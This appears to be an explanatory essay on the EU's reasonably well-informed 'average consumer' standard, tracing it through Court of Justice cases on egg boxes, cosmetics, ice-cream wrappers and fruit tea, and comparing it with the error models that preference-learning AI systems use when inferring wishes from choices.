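# The EU average-consumer benchmark and the vulnerable-consumer exception, compared with the error models used in preference learning

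## Background: judging sales practices and learning from choices

Courts and authorities in the European Union judge advertising and sales practices by how they would affect a hypothetical buyer, the average consumer. A formula dating from a 1998 judgment describes this consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Broadly speaking, a trader may not deceive or pressure him into a decision he would not otherwise have taken. The standard is in effect a model of how well people choose. Computer scientists build the same kind of model into AI systems that infer what people want from what they buy, click on or rate highly, because the designers also have to allow for people's mistakes.

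*Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* describes how the Italian lender Compass Banca sold loans together with insurance policies between January 2015 and July 2018. The insurance covered personal events, such as health problems, that had no connection with the loan. Customers could get the loan without buying the insurance, but the lender offered the two together and customers signed both contracts at the same time. One can ask whether the lender's way of selling distorted a customer's choice, and what one can infer from her signature about whether she wanted the insurance.

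We can't answer either question from the signature alone. If customers read every page and weigh it correctly, the presentation of the offer can hardly have influenced her, and her signature is good evidence that she wanted the policy. If customers in need of money tend to sign whatever the clerk puts in front of them, the presentation may well have caused the sale, and her signature is weak evidence of what she wanted. Anyone who judges the practice or tries to learn her wishes has to start from an assumption about what mistakes people in her position make, and how often.

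### The directive and the Court

The legal assumption is part of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD. A directive binds member states to a result and leaves each to pass national rules that achieve it. Italy did so in its Consumer Code, where Article 20 repeats the UCPD's general prohibition almost word for word. As Emiliou recalls, the Court of Justice has held that the UCPD fully harmonises the field, so states may not adopt stricter rules, even to protect consumers better. Article 3(9) of the UCPD makes an exception for financial services and immovable property.

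In November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the UCPD with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package* expects this to end late and divergent national versions, and reports that the core of the UCPD would be kept. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) cautions that Parliament and Council have yet to take positions on the proposal.

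National authorities and courts apply the rules to traders. When a national court is unsure what EU law means, it pauses its case, sends questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and then uses the answers to decide the dispute. This happened in Compass Banca's case. In April 2019 the Italian competition authority prohibited the lender's practice as aggressive and fined the lender €4.7 million. The lender lost before a regional court and appealed to the Council of State, which referred five questions in October 2022. In the first, the Italian judges asked whether the average consumer must be a fully rational buyer, or whether the concept can also reflect research on how people actually decide. Emiliou assisted the Court's judges as an Advocate General, and his opinion gave them non-binding advice on how to reply.

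This division of labour has shaped the average-consumer standard. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg describes the average consumer in general terms, and a national court in Rome or Vienna, for example, must then decide whether a particular form or brochure would have misled that consumer.

### The order of the tests

A practice can be unfair under the UCPD on four grounds. Article 5 starts with the most general, but starting with the most specific is easier.

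Annex I blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody needs to assess how the average consumer would react to them. For example, a trader may not tell a consumer that the trader's job is at risk unless the consumer buys, or give the false impression that the consumer has won a prize. The list is exhaustive, so member states cannot add to it. Emiliou found that it does not include selling a loan and an insurance policy in a way that makes them look inseparable, and concluded that the Italian authorities had to examine that practice on its facts.

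The next ground is that the practice is misleading. Article 6 covers false information and any presentation likely to deceive the average consumer, "even if the information is factually correct". Article 7 covers omissions, where the trader leaves out, hides or obscures material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. The Italian authority complained that Compass Banca had failed to tell clients that the insurance was optional. This failure resembles such an omission, although the authority pursued the practice as aggressive.

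Articles 8 and 9 cover aggressive practices, which significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. A trader exerts undue influence by exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Courts consider factors such as the timing, place and persistence of the practice, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

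A practice that these rules do not cover may still fall under the general clause in Article 5(2) if it is contrary to professional diligence and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to do so. Professional diligence is the special skill and care that one may reasonably expect of a trader towards consumers, in keeping with honest market practice or good faith in the trade.

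Team4 Travel, an agency in Innsbruck, sold skiing holidays to British school groups. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Une pratique commerciale trompeuse vis-à-vis du consommateur est déloyale et, partant, interdite* (2013), its brochure for the winter of 2012 presented certain hotels as available on certain dates exclusively through Team4. The hotels had promised this exclusivity but broken the promise, and Soulier Avocats' *Unfair commercial practices* reports that the agency did not know this when it sent out the brochure. The Austrian Supreme Court asked whether a trader who had met the demands of professional diligence could escape the prohibition on misleading practices. IPPT's *No need for professional diligence check in cases of misleading practice* (2013) reproduces the Court of Justice's answer that a practice which meets all the criteria of Article 6(1)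 is unfair without any separate inquiry into diligence. A careful and honest trader can therefore break the law if his statement would mislead the average consumer, and the outcome depends heavily on how easily the court thinks that consumer is misled.

### Material distortion and the average consumer

Under Article 2(e), a trader materially distorts consumers' behaviour when he uses a practice to "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision" and so causes the consumer to take a transactional decision that the consumer would not have taken without it. This definition does not require proof that the purchase was bad for the consumer. On Emiliou's reading, it also does not presuppose that the consumer would have made an informed decision without the practice, since it concerns only the ability to make one. A likely effect is enough, and under Article 11 a court can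 order a trader to stop without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence.

Influencing consumers is still lawful in itself. Recital 6, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, mentions product placement, brand differentiation and incentives as accepted ways to affect consumers' perceptions of products and their behaviour. The law distinguishes persuasion that leaves consumers' ability to decide intact from persuasion that appreciably impairs it, and applying this distinction requires some view of what that ability normally consists of.

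A transactional decision is any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right in relation to it. A decision not to act also counts, such as letting an unwanted policy run on. *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* (Esposito and Ferreira) cites *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), in which the Court extended the term to decisions directly related to the decision whether to buy, such as the decision to enter a shop.

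Online, the term "transactional decision" may be broader still. The version of the UCPD that has applied since 28 May 2022 includes digital services and digital content in its definition of products. The European Commission's December 2021 guidance on the UCPD, as quoted by the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2024), gives scrolling through a feed, viewing advertising and clicking on a link as examples of transactional decisions. Such guidance does not bind the courts, but if they follow it, traders must not use unfair means to bring about even the small acts from which websites gather data about their users.

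Recital 18 of the UCPD describes the average consumer. It gives the familiar formula, adds that courts should take "social, cultural and linguistic factors" into account, and refers to the Court's case law for the interpretation. When a trader aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the benchmark is the average member of that group. Article 5(3) adds a further exception for especially vulnerable groups. The recital also states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". National courts and authorities have to use their own judgment, with regard to the case law, to determine how the average consumer would typically react in a given case.

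The UCPD sets no percentage of deceived customers above which a practice becomes unfair, and a judge does not have to commission a survey. This keeps cases short and lets the standard vary with the product and the setting, but it leaves unclear what a judge should do with good evidence about real people. Esposito and Ferreira face this problem when they argue that addictive features of online platforms are unfair. They cite a review of research on adolescents and social media. In the studies that looked at individuals, about 10 to 15 per cent of adolescents experienced negative effects on their well-being, about as many experienced positive ones, and most experienced little or no effect. This finding does not settle whether the average user's decisions are distorted, because recital 18 does not make the share of people affected decisive and the studies measured well-being rather than decisions.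 Esposito and Ferreira admit that lawyers have no specific guidance for translating such results into a legal conclusion.

### What a preference learner does

A preference learner is an AI system or algorithm that infers what people want from their choices or ratings. Its designers give it a record of the options people had and the ones they took. It searches for a description of their wants that would make those choices likely, then uses that description to select what to offer next. Online shops recommend goods this way, and music services recommend songs. Chatbot developers collect people's judgments of which of two answers is better and train the chatbot to produce the kind of answers people preferred.

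Social media feeds are a similar case. Esposito and Ferreira describe algorithms that analyse data about users, predict their behaviour and tailor what each user sees to their earlier interactions. Such a system becomes a preference learner when its designers go beyond predicting clicks and treat clicks, or time spent, as a sign of what the user would like. Esposito and Ferreira mainly argue that the design of many platforms leads people to spend more time on them than they intended. If so, designers who counted every extra minute as a sign of liking would mistake an effect of their own design for the user's wishes. Esposito and Ferreira base their argument on general research into habit and reward and on marketing handbooks, and they acknowledge that the size of the effect on users' behaviour is hard to measure.

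The algorithm cannot work out from the data which choices were mistakes. Suppose three of the lender's customers sign both contracts. One has long wanted insurance against illness. Another wrongly believes that she will not get the loan without it. The third knows that the policy is optional and does not want it, but needs the money that afternoon and fears that refusing will delay the loan. The three purchases look identical in the record. A thousand more signatures from the same counter would not help, because customers of all three kinds would keep signing.

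Data from different conditions can help. The Italian authority wanted Compass Banca to leave seven days between the two signatures. A customer who had thought the policy compulsory would then have time to learn otherwise, and might never return to sign. The lender called this disproportionate and offered instead to contact customers seven days after they had signed, ask whether they still wanted the insurance, and pay the premium for that week. Both arrangements would have produced more informative records than a single sitting, but the two sets of records could easily have disagreed. Under the authority's plan, a customer who wanted the insurance but never got round to returning would look like someone who did not want it. Under the lender's plan, a customer who found it easier to say yes on the telephone would look like someone who did. To correct either figure, an analyst must again make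 an assumption about error, in this case about how strong these tendencies are.

The court's task is easier than a preference learner's in one respect, because the court does not have to determine what any particular customer wanted. To find a distortion, it has to conclude that the average consumer would probably have decided differently without the practice. A preference learner has to infer what the person wants. Its designers usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, though not always. There is a mathematical proof that choices alone, however many, cannot show whether such an assumption is correct.

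## The egg boxes of 1998: the origin of the average-consumer formula

The average-consumer formula comes from a dispute over egg boxes. According to the European Court of Justice's *Gut Springenheide GmbH, Rudolf Tusky and Oberkreisdirektor des Kreises Steinfurt* (1998), the German company Gut Springenheide sold eggs in packs marked "6-Korn – 10 frische Eier" ("six-grain – 10 fresh eggs"). The company said the six cereals made up 60 per cent of its hens' feed mix. Each pack also contained a slip of paper praising the feed's effect on egg quality.

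The food inspection office of the Steinfurt district repeatedly told the company of its reservations about the name and the slip, and in July 1989 it ordered the company to remove both. The company's director, Rudolf Tusky, received a fine the following year. He and the company sued before the administrative court in Münster and lost, then lost again on appeal. The appeal judges held that the packs were likely to mislead a significant proportion of consumers because the name and the slip falsely implied that the hens ate only the six cereals and that the eggs had particular characteristics.

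The name did not state that the hens ate nothing else, so the case depended on what buyers would infer from it. The appeal court had decided that question without an expert's report. Gut Springenheide and Tusky objected to the lack of a report when they took the case to the Federal Administrative Court. They also argued that the name and the slip gave buyers vital information.

The Federal Administrative Court thought the outcome depended on a 1990 European regulation on marketing eggs. The regulation let producers print sales messages on their packs as long as these were not likely to mislead "the purchaser". The German judges asked the Court of Justice whether they had to find out what actual consumers expected, or whether the purchaser was a legal concept that judges could interpret without regard to those expectations. If actual expectations counted, they wanted to know whether to look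 at the informed average consumer or the casual one, and whether the proportion of consumers who had to share an expectation could be stated as a percentage. If the purchaser was a legal concept, they asked for a definition.

### Measured and presumed expectations

Suppose a survey of 1,000 egg buyers found that 150 took "six-grain" to mean that the hens ate only those six grains. A court that measures actual expectations has to decide whether 15 per cent is enough for a ban. A court that works from presumed expectations has to decide whether the average consumer, who may be more careful than those 150 buyers, would make the same mistake.

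A survey can correct a judge's mistaken idea of how people read labels. *Irreführungs- und Verwechslungsgefahr im Lauterkeits- und Markenrecht* (Ulbrich 2005), a German doctoral thesis on misleading advertising and trade marks, lists question wording, sample choice and cost among the difficulties with surveys. Working from presumed expectations is cheaper and lets a trader get legal advice before printing the packs. But the trader then depends on judges' beliefs about shoppers, which nobody has to check.

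The answer mattered to German courts because their own law protected careless buyers. Ulbrich describes the older German standard as the hasty and inexperienced consumer. Such a buyer might glance at the egg box, see "six-grain" and not consider what else was in the feed.

German courts also intervened when a statement misled only a small minority. In the case that led to the European Court of Justice's *Estée Lauder Cosmetics GmbH & Co. OHG v Lancaster Group GmbH* (2000), the regional court in Cologne explained that German case law prohibited the name of a cosmetic if it misled a "not inconsiderable number" of consumers, meaning about 10 to 15 per cent. The regional court in Berlin used a range of 10 to 20 per cent in the case that led to the Court's *Clinique* (1994).

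German courts assumed that buyers read a pack hastily, and the percentage determined how many had to misread it before a court would step in. A trader could lose a name if 15 per cent of buyers misunderstood it, even if the other 85 per cent understood it and perhaps found it useful. Gulmann, the Advocate General in the Clinique case, wrote that German courts applied a stricter standard than those of most other member states, which gave a relatively high level of protection. He added that they were especially strict about products that seemed to promise medical effects.

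### The Court's answer

The Court of Justice answered the three questions together on 16 July 1998. It first noted that several other European laws contained similar bans on misleading consumers, including the rules on food labelling and wine and a 1984 directive on misleading advertising. Its answer was therefore likely to affect much more than the sale of eggs.

The Court then turned to six earlier cases in which it had decided for itself whether a name or statement was misleading, because it had enough information and the solution was clear enough. In those cases, it said, it had considered what a "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" average consumer could be presumed to expect, without ordering an expert's report or a survey. It concluded that national courts should generally be able to do the same.

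In other cases the Court had left the decision to the national court. One of these, from 1992, concerned cars imported into France and advertised as new. They had been registered abroad before import but never driven on a road. The Court held that the word "new" could be misleading if the advertisement concealed the registration and a significant number of consumers would have been put off by knowing about it. It also held that advertising the cars' lower prices was misleading only if a significant number of buyers did not know that the cars came with fewer accessories.

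The European Court of Justice inferred from such cases that it had never ruled out surveys. A national court may order a survey or an expert's report if it finds it particularly difficult to assess whether a statement is misleading. National law sets the conditions for doing so, and the national court uses the result to guide its own judgment. European law had no rule on what percentage of consumers must be misled to justify a ban, so the national court had to determine it under national law.

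The Court left it to the German judges to decide whether the "six-grain" packs were misleading, but it rejected the French government's argument that the name was unlawful in any event. France had pointed out that egg producers could use only certain terms for the type of farming, such as "free range eggs". The Court replied that those terms concerned the space available to the hens, and that producers remained free to describe the feed.

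The Court's account of its earlier cases is a little too neat. It cited six, including Clinique, but the Clinique judgment mentions neither an average consumer nor any of the three qualities in the formula. In that case, the Court looked at where the products were sold and how they were presented, and decided that the name was not misleading enough to justify a ban. The 1998 formula therefore stated an assumption that had been only implicit in at least one of the earlier cases. Some scholars trace the wording to Mars, a 1995 case about ice-cream bars.

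Duivenvoorde (2015), in *Thematic Analysis*, a chapter of a book on the consumer standards in the UCPD, separates the three qualities. "Well-informed" refers to what the buyer knows independently of what the trader tells him. In a case about jam, for example, the Court assumed that the average consumer knows that garden fruit contains traces of air pollution. "Observant" describes how closely he studies the information on offer, and "circumspect" how critically he treats it. In the egg case, being well-informed might include knowing that hens usually eat a mixture of things. An observant buyer would read the slip in the pack, and a circumspect one would remember that the seller had written it.

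The Court's answer leaves unclear how a survey percentage relates to the presumed consumer. A survey of all egg buyers includes people who are less careful than the average consumer, so finding that 15 per cent misunderstand the name doesn't show whether the average consumer would. A national court that treated 15 per cent as decisive would in effect bring back the old German test, and the 1998 judgment does not clearly forbid this. Ulbrich argues that courts should decide the matter as a legal judgment and use the share of people actually misled only as an indication of how the average consumer would understand the statement. The later remark in the UCPD that its test is not statistical supports this view.

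### How free trade produced a capable buyer

The legal reasons for assuming that buyers take so much care appear in the earlier cases, not in the egg judgment itself. Most of those cases concerned goods that crossed a border.

Article 30 of the treaty that founded the European Economic Community prohibited import quotas and national rules with an equivalent effect. The Court interpreted this to cover any trading rule that could hinder trade between member states, even indirectly or potentially. A rule that treated domestic and foreign goods alike could still hinder trade, because a foreign manufacturer might have to change a product or its packaging to comply. A state could defend such a rule by showing that consumer protection or another important public interest required it. The rule also had to be proportionate, meaning that the state could not have achieved the same aim with less disruption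 to trade.

The leading example is the 1979 judgment Cassis de Dijon. A German importer wanted to sell the French blackcurrant liqueur of that name, which contained 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. German law required at least 25 per cent for such liqueurs. The German government argued, among other things, that the minimum protected consumers against unfair practices by producers who lowered the alcohol content. The Court replied that a label showing the origin and alcohol content would give buyers suitable information, and held that the German rule unlawfully obstructed imports.

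A label disrupts trade less than a ban, but it can replace the ban only if buyers read and understand it. The more attentive the court assumes buyers are, the more often a label will be enough, and the fewer national bans will survive. If the court had assumed that buyers never look at labels, Germany's minimum would have been easier to defend. Capotorti, the Advocate General in the case, rejected the idea that consumers were generally so incapable. He reasoned that if they were, attempts to protect them would fail unless the state imposed a single national product with a fixed and strictly controlled composition.

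The Clinique case applied the same reasoning to a name. Estée Lauder sold cosmetics as "Clinique" in other European countries, but since 1972 it had called them "Linique" in Germany because of the strict German case law. When it decided to use "Clinique" there to save on packaging and advertising, a German trade association sued, arguing that buyers would expect medicinal effects because *Klinik* is German for a hospital. The Berlin court considered ordering a survey but first asked the Court of Justice whether European law allowed a ban at all.

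The European Court of Justice found that requiring a different name in a single country obstructed trade by making it more expensive. It then considered whether consumer protection made this obstacle necessary. German retailers presented the products as cosmetics and sold them only in perfumeries and the cosmetics departments of large stores, never in pharmacies. In other countries the name apparently did not mislead anyone. The Court concluded that the word's medical associations were too weak to justify a ban, so the Berlin court no longer needed a survey.

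The evidence from other countries only weakly supported this conclusion, because a French or British buyer's reaction to "Clinique" tells us little about what a German buyer associates with *Klinik*. Gulmann had raised this point in his opinion, writing that linguistic, cultural and social differences could make a name misleading in one country and harmless in another. He found it plausible that there was no real risk of anyone being misled, but if the planned survey showed that the specified percentage of Germans would be, a ban could not be dismissed in advance as unnecessary. He therefore advised the Court to leave the decision to the Berlin judges, but it did not follow his advice.

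### The "lifting" cream

In the Cologne case, Estée Lauder was on the other side, trying to stop a competitor, Lancaster, from selling a firming cream called "Monteil Firming Action Lifting Extreme Creme" in Germany. Estée Lauder claimed that buyers would expect results comparable to a surgical facelift, especially in how long they lasted. Lancaster admitted that the effects did not last as long as those of surgery, but said that the cream had a significant firming effect and that buyers did not expect results comparable to a facelift. It added that nobody had objected to the name in other member states, and that new packaging for Germany alone would be a disproportionate expense.

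German case law favoured Estée Lauder. In 1996 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had upheld a ban on another "lifting" cream whose effect wore off within 2 to 24 hours. It found that a not inconsiderable number of consumers expected a longer effect and that the name had been important in their decision to buy. The Cologne court wondered whether it could still apply this case law, because the European average consumer seemed more alert than the German one. Perhaps a name now had to mislead more than 10 to 15 per cent of consumers before a court could ban it.

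In its reply, the European Court of Justice explained the average-consumer formula more openly than it had in the egg case. The formula came from weighing the risk of misleading consumers against the free movement of goods, and the Court described it as a test based on proportionality. It applied the test to cosmetics where a mistake about the product could not endanger public health. This limit makes sense if the test comes from weighing interests, since a mistake about a medicine could harm the buyer's health, which is more serious than losing money on a disappointing face cream.

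The Court then told the Cologne judges to consider whether social, cultural or linguistic factors could give "lifting" a different meaning for German consumers than for consumers elsewhere. They also had to consider whether the instructions for use made it clear enough that the effect was short-lived, and so could correct a false impression created by the name. The Court thought that, at first sight, the average consumer "ought not to expect" lasting effects from such a cream, but it left the final decision to the Cologne court.

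These instructions gave national differences a formal place in the test. Gulmann, who had argued for their importance in 1993, was now one of the five judges. What "lifting" means to German shoppers is a question of fact, and a survey is an obvious way to answer it, but "ought not to expect" describes how a sensible buyer should think. Duivenvoorde identifies this as a basic uncertainty in the standard, since "average" suggests that courts should look at how consumers actually behave, while several of the Court's judgments describe how consumers should behave if they want protection.

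The Court of Justice did not give the Cologne court a figure. It repeated that national courts had to set the percentage under their own law, and that they could order a survey or an expert opinion. But a German court could ban the cream only if the name misled the average consumer.

In practice, German courts stopped using the hasty buyer as their standard. In January 1999 the European Court of Justice had already given the Federal Court of Justice the same formula in a dispute over sparkling wine, *Verbraucherschutzverein eV and Sektkellerei G.C. Kessler GmbH und Co*. According to Ulbrich, the German court adopted the European model in *Orient-Teppichmuster*, a decision on carpets. He attributes the change to pressure from European law and sees no sign that German lawyers had come to doubt the old standard on their own. The German legislature also made changes, such as repealing two provisions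 of its unfair competition law after the European Court of Justice ruled against a German ban on certain price comparisons in a 1993 case about the cosmetics company Yves Rocher.

### The dispute over the new standard

Some German lawyers welcomed the change. In *Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, Dauses (1998) complained that German courts wrongly portrayed the consumer as helpless and immature. He thought that buyers with enough information could make rational decisions and benefit from a single European market. On this view, the buyer's autonomy reconciles manufacturers' interest in selling across Europe with buyers' economic interests, which buyers protect by choosing well.

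The argument from proportionality does not require such a favourable opinion of consumers. A ban on a name affects everyone who would have bought the product, including those who understood the name correctly. It also imposes costs on the trader, who may pass them on to customers or stay out of the country. If the name's only harm is that a minority of buyers expect a face cream to work for longer than it does, a ban can do more harm than good, even if the survey that found this minority is sound.

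Free trade is also a reason to distrust surveys of existing expectations. In its 1987 judgment on Germany's beer purity law, the Court said that consumers' ideas about a product vary between countries and change over time, and that a state must not use its laws to preserve existing habits for the benefit of domestic producers. Buyers who have only seen one kind of beer or liqueur under a given name will expect that kind. A survey would record their expectation accurately, but the disputed national rule may have created it.

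Critics mainly complained that the standard demanded too much of buyers and left those who fell short without protection. Duivenvoorde quotes the consumer lawyer Geraint Howells, who said in 2005 that the reasonably informed, observant and circumspect consumer was probably an "idealised image" of how people behave. Duivenvoorde takes the Court's case law on labels to mean that a consumer is expected to read them "or else he or she does not deserve protection". He attributes these sometimes unrealistic expectations to the Court's wish to protect free movement and its view that consumers should generally look after themselves.

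The complaint has force even if the Court is right about the average buyer. A name that misled 15 per cent of buyers was unlawful under the German test, but may be lawful under the new one because most people understand it. The 15 per cent are unlikely to be a random selection of the public. People who read poorly, know little about the product or have to shop in a hurry are probably overrepresented among them, and they may be misled again by the next product. Dauses's claim that German consumers are not helpless does little to answer this, since it concerns consumers in general.

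Gulmann also objected that it was primarily for each member state to decide how much to protect its consumers, even if the result was a barrier to trade. The 1984 directive on misleading advertising expressly allowed states to protect consumers more extensively than it required. A country could regard it as a legitimate political choice to shield its least careful buyers and accept fewer imports or higher prices in return. When the Court itself ruled on the name "Clinique", it took that choice away from Germany in that case.

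Courts could already take account of less capable consumers if they were the advertisement's audience. In the case of the imported cars, the Court had told the French court to bear in mind the consumers to whom the advertising was addressed, and the 1984 directive defined misleading advertising by its effect on the people it addressed or reached. This did not help a careless buyer of "six-grain" eggs, because the company sold them to the general public. He would be protected only if the judges in his country thought the average consumer could make the same mistake.

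## The ice-cream bar and the tea box: the presumed consumer and real buyers

The Court of Justice has sometimes decided what the average consumer would understand without any evidence about actual buyers. In 1995, three years before the egg judgment, it did so in one sentence about the wrapper of an ice-cream bar. Two researchers based in the Netherlands later tested the Court's claim.

### The "+10%" wrapper

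A French company in the Mars group made Mars, Snickers, Bounty and Milky Way ice-cream bars and packed them in the same wrappers for all of Europe. According to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Verein gegen Unwesen in Handel und Gewerbe Köln e.V. v Mars GmbH* (1995), each bar contained 10 per cent more than usual during a short publicity campaign, and its wrapper had a coloured band marked "+ 10%". A Cologne association that combats unfair competition sued Mars's German company, which imported the bars.

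The association argued that the marking led buyers to expect the old price. It said a retailer who charged more would deceive them, while one who felt bound to keep the old price would lose the freedom to set his own, which German law protected. The Court replied that Mars had not used the campaign to raise its prices and that there was no evidence of retailers doing so. If a retailer did deceive buyers, Germany could act against him, but the possibility alone did not justify a general ban that hindered imports. The Court also thought brief pressure on shops not to raise prices was good for consumers.

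The other complaint was about the size of the band. It covered much more than a tenth of the wrapper, and Purnhagen and van Herpen (2017), in *Can Bonus Packs Mislead Consumers?*, put it at nearly 30 per cent. The association said buyers would think the coloured area showed how much extra ice cream they were getting. Everyone in the case accepted that the printed figure was accurate.

The Court rejected this complaint in one sentence, presuming that reasonably circumspect consumers know "there is not necessarily a link" between the size of such a marking and the size of the increase. It cited no survey and did not leave the question to the Cologne court. The reporting judge was Gulmann, who as Advocate General had wanted to leave the Clinique case to the Berlin judges.

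The presumption is plausible as a claim about what people know. Shoppers are used to seeing small improvements advertised in large letters, and few would say, if asked, that a band has to be drawn to scale. But the association's complaint was about how much extra ice cream buyers would think they were getting, and a buyer who knows the band isn't drawn to scale can still let it affect his estimate.

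### The same band on a coffee pack

Purnhagen, a lawyer, and van Herpen, a consumer researcher, expected this because of anchoring. When people estimate a quantity, their answers tend to move towards a value they have just come across. Earlier research had found the effect even when the value was plainly uninformative and when the researchers had told people to correct for it. The ice-cream wrapper had two such values, the printed percentage and the coloured area.

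The Mars wrapper was no longer on the market, so Purnhagen and van Herpen used a pack of decaffeinated coffee from a Dutch supermarket. It held 550 grams instead of 500, and the words "+10% free" appeared in a yellow area equal to 28 per cent of the original pack. They edited the picture to make three more versions: one with a yellow area of the correct size, one with "+10% free" but no yellow area, and one with the large yellow area and the words "extra contents" but no percentage.

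The researchers randomly assigned 126 students at a Dutch university, with an average age of 22, to one of the four packs. Each student rated eight statements about the pack, such as whether its text was easy to read, which made them look at it without drawing attention to the bonus. The researchers then took the pack away and asked the students a few questions about the campus. Finally, the students estimated the extra volume by marking it on an outline of the pack, rating on a seven-point scale whether the pack had offered a lot of bonus volume, and giving a percentage.

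| Pack | Marked edge of the extra coffee, in mm from the top (correct: 20) | "A lot of bonus volume" (1–7) | Estimated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large area, "10% free" | 39.4 | 4.62 | 13.8 |
| Correct area, "10% free" | 21.7 | 4.06 | 14.0 |
| "10% free", no area | 27.2 | 4.20 | 14.3 |
| Large area, no figure | 45.6 | 5.32 | 22.5 |

The effect is clearest in the marks on the outline. Students who saw the original pack marked almost twice as much extra coffee as it contained, while those who saw the correct area marked close to the right amount. Of the 29 students who saw the original pack, 83 per cent marked too much and 52 per cent marked more than double the correct amount. The 16 of them who correctly reported the figure of 10 per cent still made marks averaging 32.8 millimetres.

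The three measures are a little less consistent than Purnhagen and van Herpen say. On the rating scale, the difference between the large and the correct area narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The percentage estimates did not differ at all between the three packs that carried the figure. The students could apparently remember the number about equally well whatever the size of the yellow area, and the area affected them mainly when they had to picture the volume.

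A less troubling explanation is that some students may have drawn the yellow area from memory, so their marks would reflect what they remembered of the design more than how much coffee they thought they were getting. The higher ratings for the original pack suggest that the area also affected their impression of the coffee, but that evidence is weaker.

Unlike an ordinary consumer survey, the experiment included packs without the disputed feature. Students who saw only the words "10% free" also marked too much, at 27.2 millimetres, so a survey that counted everyone who misjudged the volume would have overstated the effect of the yellow area. The researchers isolated the design's effect by comparing the large area with the correct one. A court has to make the same comparison when it asks whether a practice led consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

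The study was small and covered one product in one country. The students could not look at the pack while they made their estimates, although a shopper could. Purnhagen and van Herpen think the effect could be stronger among the general population, because students are better educated and those in the study had no distractions.

The experiment's results count against the Court's conclusion that an oversized band does not mislead a circumspect buyer about the size of the increase. Even students who knew the correct figure overestimated the volume when they had to draw it. The experiment did not test the presumption behind that conclusion, because nobody asked the students whether a band has to match the increase. They might well have agreed with the Court that it does not.

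### From a wrong impression to a different purchase

The Court decided the Mars case under the rules on free trade, ten years before the UCPD. Under Article 6 of the UCPD, a deceptive presentation is misleading only if it causes, or is likely to cause, the average consumer to take a different transactional decision. Purnhagen and van Herpen pointed out that they had not tested whether the presentation changed buyers' decisions. A buyer who overestimates the extra coffee might have bought the pack anyway.

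A follow-up experiment, published in 2021, examined purchases with 309 students at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. The product was a gingerbread with 20 per cent extra, but the coloured area on its original wrapper covered nearly 30 per cent. Some students saw this wrapper with the correct percentage, some saw it without a percentage, and others saw a version with a coloured area of the correct size. All of them also saw an ordinary gingerbread of the same brand, either beside the bonus pack or after it.

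The students again overestimated the extra volume. It took up 5 centimetres of the pack, but they marked 7.3 centimetres on average when the area had the correct size and 8.7 when it was too large, even with the correct percentage printed on it. Seeing the ordinary gingerbread next to the bonus pack did not make their estimates noticeably more accurate.

However, the size of the coloured area did not affect the students' stated intention to buy the gingerbread. At the end, each student could take home the bonus gingerbread, the ordinary one or €1.50 in cash, and the size of the area had no clear effect on this choice either. When the two gingerbreads lay side by side, students expressed more interest in buying the bonus pack, whichever wrapper it had. They may have liked the idea of getting extra without caring much about the amount.

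If people buy ice cream that way, the result in the Mars judgment may also be right under the UCPD, though for a different reason. Buyers would misjudge the size of the increase, but the mistake would not change what they bought, so it would not show up in a record of their purchases.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the area affects people's estimates. The researchers chose the number of students based on the size of the effect on perception in the coffee experiment, so they could have missed a smaller effect on choice. The gingerbread's coloured area was also only about one and a half times too large, compared with almost three times in the Mars case. The students gave up a small reward instead of paying with their own money, and they chose between two products, not from a full shelf. The experiment therefore gives a court a reason to ask for proof that an exaggerated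 band affects sales, but it does not establish that such bands never do.

### The jam jar and the tea box

In the Mars case, the Court presumed that buyers know something about advertising, and in cases about food it has also presumed that they read labels. The Cologne association that had sued Mars objected to an Austrian strawberry jam sold in Germany as "naturrein", or naturally pure. The jam contained pectin, a gelling agent, as well as traces or residues of lead, cadmium and pesticides. In *Verein gegen Unwesen in Handel und Gewerbe Köln eV v Adolf Darbo* (2000), the European Court of Justice held that European labelling law did not rule out the description.

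On the pectin, the Court thought that consumers who care about a product's composition will first read the list of ingredients, where the producer had disclosed it (Incardona and Poncibò, 2007, *The average consumer, the unfair commercial practices directive, and the cognitive revolution*). For the residues, the Court relied instead on what it presumed buyers to know about garden fruit.

The presumption about the list treats a failure to read it as a sign of indifference, but a buyer may care a great deal about the ingredients and still not read the list because he thinks the front of the package has already told him what he wants to know. The presumption still has some logic, since reading a label takes only a few seconds. Someone who doesn't bother probably doesn't mind whether his jam contains pectin, and the description "naturally pure" is unlikely to have affected his choice.

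The German company Teekanne sold a fruit tea called "Felix Himbeer-Vanille Abenteuer" ("Felix raspberry and vanilla adventure"). The European Court of Justice's *Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände v Teekanne GmbH & Co. KG* (2015) describes a box with pictures of raspberries and vanilla flowers, the words "fruit tea with natural flavourings" and a golden seal reading "only natural ingredients". The tea contained no raspberry or vanilla, and no flavouring made from them. The ingredients list on one side of the box named hibiscus, apple, blackberry leaves and other plants, along with "natural flavouring with a taste of vanilla" and "natural flavouring with a taste of raspberry".

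A German federation of consumer organisations sued Teekanne and won in the Düsseldorf regional court, but the appeal court reversed the decision. It thought the ingredients list made it perfectly clear that the flavourings only tasted like raspberry and vanilla, and it took the Court of Justice's case law to mean that a correct and complete list rules out deception.

The Federal Court of Justice disagreed. It thought the pictures and slogans could give even a reasonably observant and circumspect consumer a false idea of what was in the tea, and could discourage the consumer from looking at the ingredient list, which was in much smaller print. It asked the Court of Justice whether a box may suggest that an ingredient is present when only the list shows that it isn't.

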